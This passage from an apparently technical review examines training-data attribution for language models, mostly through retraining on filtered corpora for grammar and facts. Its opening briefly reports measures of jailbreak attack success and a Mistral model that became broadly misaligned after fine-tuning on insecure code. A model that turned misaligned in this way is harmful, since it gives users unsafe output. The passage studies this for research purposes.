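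They also varied the share of data removed for Llama 3.2 1B. Attack success fell from 38.0% with no removal to 33.7% at 10% and 30.3% at 20%, then rose to 39.0% at 40%. They infer that the method runs out of harmful examples after about 20%. Removing a random 40% of the data would show how much of the rise comes from losing that much data.

A matched control would remove the same percentage of each collection as SafeTulu did, but choose the examples at random. This would keep the new balance of safety data, mathematics and conversation. If attack success fell just as far, the change in the mixture would explain the result, while a smaller fall would mean that the ranking within the collections also contributed.

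In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues used closely matched texts but did not remove any. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 similar examples of secure code, using a Mistral model that had become broadly misaligned after training on the insecure ones. The insecure example had the higher gradient similarity to the model's harmful answers in 87% of random pairs, up from 43% before that fine-tuning. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 55% to 60%.

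The code was the same before and after fine-tuning, so its wording alone can't explain the change in Mistral. But the misaligned model had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, and that alone could make their gradients differ. Researchers could test whether the higher scores correspond to a larger effect by fine-tuning a model on both kinds of code, then removing equal numbers of each in separate retraining runs.

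## Testing attribution on a corpus with one property taken out

In the removal tests so far, researchers start with an attribution ranking and retrain the model without the top documents. They can also start with a property, such as a grammatical construction, and train a model on the corpus without the documents that contain it. If this model lacks an ability that the original model has, the ability probably came from the removed documents, and a good attribution method should find them.

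Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in this way, in three steps:

1. Split the training corpus into the sentences that have the property and the sentences that don't.
2. Train a full model on everything and a filtered model on only the sentences without the property. Keep the test queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Rank the training sentences by their influence on the full model for each of these queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property. This share is the precision@10.

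The models were of the GPT-2 type and were trained from scratch. They had 125 million parameters for training sets of 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and 356 million for larger sets. The text came from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed documents (up to 5.6 billion tokens), and from English Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens).

The three gradient methods were plain gradient similarity, TrackStar without its optimiser correction, and K-FAC. All three compressed each layer's gradient to 64 by 64 values and scaled gradients to unit length, so they differed only in the curvature matrix. BM25 was the baseline. To save computation, each method ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

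### A grammatical query, step by step

Each grammatical query is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The property here is the use of a reflexive pronoun, so the filter removes every sentence that contains "himself", "herself" or a similar word. The full model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, got 750 of 1,000 test pairs right, and the filtered model got 499, which is no better than guessing. The full model got 354 pairs right that the filtered model got wrong.

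Suppose the boy's pair is one of the 354. K-FAC scores every sampled training sentence for its influence on "The boy hurt himself" and on "The boy hurt herself", then subtracts the second score from the first, as in the contrastive queries described earlier. If "The teacher blamed himself" is in the top ten, it counts as a hit, but "The boy hurt his knee" would count as a miss, even though it also links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. On average, about three of K-FAC's top ten were hits.

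All of BM25's top ten results were hits. Because of the contrast, keyword search can match only the pronoun, and any sentence that contains "himself" has the property by definition. The perfect score is therefore not evidence of influence.

### A factual query, step by step

The factual queries come from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts that each link two entities. Marie Curie's birthplace would go through the procedure as follows:

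- At least ten sentences in the corpus must name both Curie and Warsaw. With fewer, the model would have had little chance to learn the fact.
- The full model compares Warsaw with other candidate places in three wordings, such as "was born in" and "the birthplace of". It has learned the fact only if Warsaw comes first in all three.
- The filter removes every sentence that names both Curie and Warsaw. It also removes sentences that name only one of them, provided that name occurs in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Without this limit, a fact about France would remove a large part of the corpus.
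- The fact stays in the test if the filtered model puts another place first in at least one wording.
- Each method then ranks the training sentences, and a sentence counts as a hit only if it names both Curie and Warsaw.

The encyclopaedia sentence that gives Curie's birthplace would be a hit, but a sentence from her biography about her Nobel prizes would not, even if the filter had removed it too.

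Filtering had much less effect on facts than on grammar. The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, and the filtered model had still learned 398 of them, so only the other 261 could be used as queries. For Common Corpus, 52 out of 113 facts could be used.

Sindlinger and colleagues also trained only one filtered model per corpus for all the facts. Its training data would have lacked the sentences about every fact the full model had learned, not only those about Curie. If the filtered model failed on her birthplace, the cause might be the removal of sentences about other people born in Warsaw.

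### How many of the removed sentences the methods found

The table gives the results for the largest Common Corpus model. The last three columns are precision@10 with the contrastive ranking.

| Property and example | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Queries kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
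| Question order: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Polarity item: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Reflexive: "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

(Polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question. The paper calls the second property "wh-island effects", but the test sentences come from a set on a different restriction, which keeps "which" next to its noun.)

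For facts, precision was at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 roughly matched K-FAC on question order but did worse than the best gradient method on facts, quantifiers and polarity items. In the polarity example, the two sentences differ only in the word "not", which is also common in sentences without a polarity item.

K-FAC's lead on grammar fits the earlier evidence that a better curvature estimate helps. TrackStar may score low on question order because it shrinks directions common to the test queries, and all the queries in a grammatical test share the property the method should find. The factual queries share templates but name different entities, which would explain why TrackStar did better on them.

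Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers, question order and facts, but much lower precision for reflexives and polarity items. To use the contrast, someone tracing an ordinary output would have to supply a suitable wrong alternative, and may not know what it should be.

The amount of training data made only a modest difference to precision, except for reflexives, where models trained on less data had higher precision. That higher precision is hard to interpret as influence. With 68 million tokens, the full model got 58.1% of the reflexive pairs right and the filtered model got 61.7%, so the removed sentences hadn't improved accuracy. Only the full model was right on 276 pairs, and only the filtered model was right on 312. Most of the 276 were probably chance differences between two models that were close to guessing. The method still found sentences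 with reflexives for those pairs, which looks more like resemblance than influence.

Chance probably also affects the queries from larger models. Among the Wikipedia facts, 261 were correct only in the full model and 158 only in the filtered one. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the 158 by interference between facts. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can lead the model to correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, which could change some answers in either direction. Training a third model with the same number of sentences removed at random would show how many queries pass the selection by chance.

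The researchers repeated the analysis with stricter definitions of learning, which required the full model to show a clear preference. Precision was nearly always higher for the learned queries than for the others, but the gap was small for reflexives and question order, the two properties with the most queries.

Precision could also be high when removal had a small effect. K-FAC did best on quantifiers, where filtering lowered the model's accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 32 for polarity items. The drop may be small partly because the filter missed some sentences. In a hand-checked sample, it caught 78% of those with the quantifier construction, so the filtered model could still learn from the rest. For question order it caught 62%, and only 62% of the sentences it removed had the construction. Some of the hits and misses are therefore labelling errors.

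### What the other high-ranking sentences contained

Most of K-FAC's misses in the grammatical tests had part of the property. For the polarity items, some misses were sentences with a negation but no polarity item. Such sentences could plausibly help the model, but negations are common in any text, so their share of the top ten is hard to interpret without knowing their share of random sentences.

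Even the hits were often close lexical matches. For the largest model, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found contained the same pronoun as the query, and fewer than 4% contained a different one. For polarity items, 79% contained the query's own item and 17% another. If the model had learned a general rule for reflexives, we might expect sentences with "themselves" to contribute to "himself" as well. The low share of other pronouns could mean that the model learns each pronoun separately, or that the method favours shared words.

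For the Wikipedia facts, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named both entities, and 66% named only one. Another 2% to 13% contained the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", without either entity, and 4% to 9% combined that wording with a different answer.

About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named a correct entity. This group overlaps with the others. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of gradients to unit length, because a single name makes up a large part of the gradient of such a short text.

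Sentences that name only one of the two entities are hard to classify as errors. If the name was rare enough, the filter removed these sentences along with those that name both. The filtered model may have failed because it was trained without the single-entity sentences, and the attribution method would then be right to return them. Precision for facts could therefore understate how well the methods did.

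### A set that matters and documents that may not

Unlike ordinary fact tracing, the split gives evidence that the model's ability depended on the marked documents, at least when its accuracy clearly drops without them. Invented facts can give similar evidence, but a split works on natural text.

The evidence applies only to the removed set as a whole. Suppose 10,000 sentences contain a reflexive and any 1,000 of them would be enough to teach the rule. Removing all 10,000 would destroy the ability, but removing any ten would change nothing. A method that returned ten of them at random would still have perfect precision.

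A second round of removal could test the ranking within the set of reflexive sentences. Researchers would retrain the model once without the 1,000 highest-ranked sentences and once without 1,000 random ones from the same set, a form of topic-matched removal. If the first model did worse, the ranking would reflect more than the presence of a reflexive.

### Learning a construction from its relatives

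A sentence without the property can also influence the model. Research on language acquisition distinguishes direct from indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes direct evidence as the observed use of a form, which a learner can take as grammatical. With indirect evidence, the learner must infer what is grammatical from other forms. For the phrase "a beautiful five days", another phrase of the same kind would be direct evidence, and "a few days" would be indirect evidence.

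Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied this construction in models trained on 100 million words. Only 2,448 of 11.5 million utterances contained it. A model passed a test item if it preferred the correct phrase to all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Accuracy was about 70% with the full corpus and 47% with every detected example removed.

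They checked whether the 47% could come from examples their search had missed. To imitate imperfect filtering, they replaced 300 of the known examples with phrases in an ungrammatical order, and their conclusions didn't change. In another experiment, models trained on an ungrammatical order in place of the real one reached only 37% on that order, so models learned the real construction better without seeing it than they learned an unnatural one from examples.

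Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions, such as "a few days is all we need", where a plural phrase takes a singular verb, much as "a beautiful five days" puts "a" before a plural noun. Models trained without these sentences gave unseen examples of the "a beautiful five days" construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing an equal amount of other text had much less effect. If an attribution method returned "a few days is all we need" for the query "a beautiful five days", the split would count it as a miss, although the retraining results support it as an influence.

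Patil and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of filtering to 15 grammatical phenomena. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which also presents this work, reports that filtering had little effect on the models' grammaticality judgements and concludes that the models can generalise from indirect evidence alone. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) likewise found no consistent effect of direct evidence, and removing it appeared to help with question formation. The paper leaves open which kinds of indirect evidence matter most.

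Oba and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result by adding evidence instead of removing it. They put invented words into the training text as either direct evidence, such as "[word] loves herself", or indirect evidence, such as "[word] helping the child loves herself". The models learned from the direct sentences but did not generalise from the indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues think this means that models in the filtering studies may have relied on leftover word combinations instead of generalising.

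The two kinds of experiment may not conflict, because they test different kinds of learning. The inserted sentences are a model's only information about an invented word, whereas a filtered corpus still contains many ordinary sentences with familiar words and related structures. Indirect evidence might therefore be enough to learn a construction from a large corpus but not to learn the properties of a new word from a few sentences.

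### Facts without both names

Facts raise the same difficulty. Nadkarni and colleagues removed joint mentions of a fact's two entities, but this only partly suppressed learning. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, but most of the learned facts survived.

This may be partly because a model can guess. Christoph and colleagues, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that models recalled some facts whose entities never occurred together in the matched text, and attributed this to a general preference for certain answers and to transfer from related facts. Sentences about other people born in Warsaw could then influence a model's answer about Curie without mentioning her.

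In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen and colleagues made a much broader change, suppressing the training signal linked to entities throughout pretraining. The models almost completely lost the ability to recall facts without a supporting text. Mentions of entities are evidently important for recall, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sentences that name both entities of a fact from that of sentences that name only one.

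### Removing influential sentences that lack the property

Removing the misses and retraining is the most direct way to find out whether they are errors. Dai and colleagues did this for the 15 phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied. They trained five models of 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked every sentence with EK-FAC, using a contrastive query built from several hundred sentence pairs for each phenomenon. They then selected the 60,000 most influential sentences without direct evidence, about 2.5% of the corpus.

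The control was a set of random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, also without direct evidence. Each retrained model had the same starting parameters and data order as its original. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new pairs more than removing the control sentences did, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

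Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences did, so shared words don't explain the effect. The effect was fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3 points.

For five phenomena, there was enough direct evidence to remove 60,000 sentences containing the construction, and this lowered accuracy less than removing influential sentences without it. In most cases, many direct examples remained. But for verb agreement across a relative clause, the 60,000 sentences were about 87% of the direct evidence, and removing them still lowered accuracy less.

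EK-FAC has low precision on this task. Direct evidence made up at most 34% of the top 60,000 sentences for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7%. The share also depends on the cutoff. For quantifiers after "there", direct evidence made up 90% of the top 100 sentences and 15% of the top 60,000, compared with 1.2% of the whole corpus. A top-ten test can therefore miss most of the indirect evidence a method finds.

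Whether an influential sentence counts as direct evidence also depends on how researchers define the property. One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Dai and colleagues counted it as indirect evidence because their filter for this phenomenon required a relative clause in the subject. Sindlinger and colleagues used test sentences from the same collection, but their filter removed every sentence with a reflexive, so they would have counted this sentence as direct evidence.

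Some of the indirect evidence was close to direct. For agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, the filter covered only the nouns in the test set. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counted as indirect evidence because "products" wasn't one of them. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand to see how often the filter missed direct evidence.

The largest drops mostly came from phenomena that the models had hardly learned. Before any removal, they got 31% of the pairs right for polarity items in questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases, removal may have changed the models' preferences for the test templates rather than their grasp of grammar.

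The control sentences also matched the influential ones in length and word frequency, but not in grammatical structure. For the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the control's rate. Other sentences with the same structures might have done as much damage. A control matched on structure would show whether EK-FAC had found especially influential sentences or only sentences with the relevant structures.
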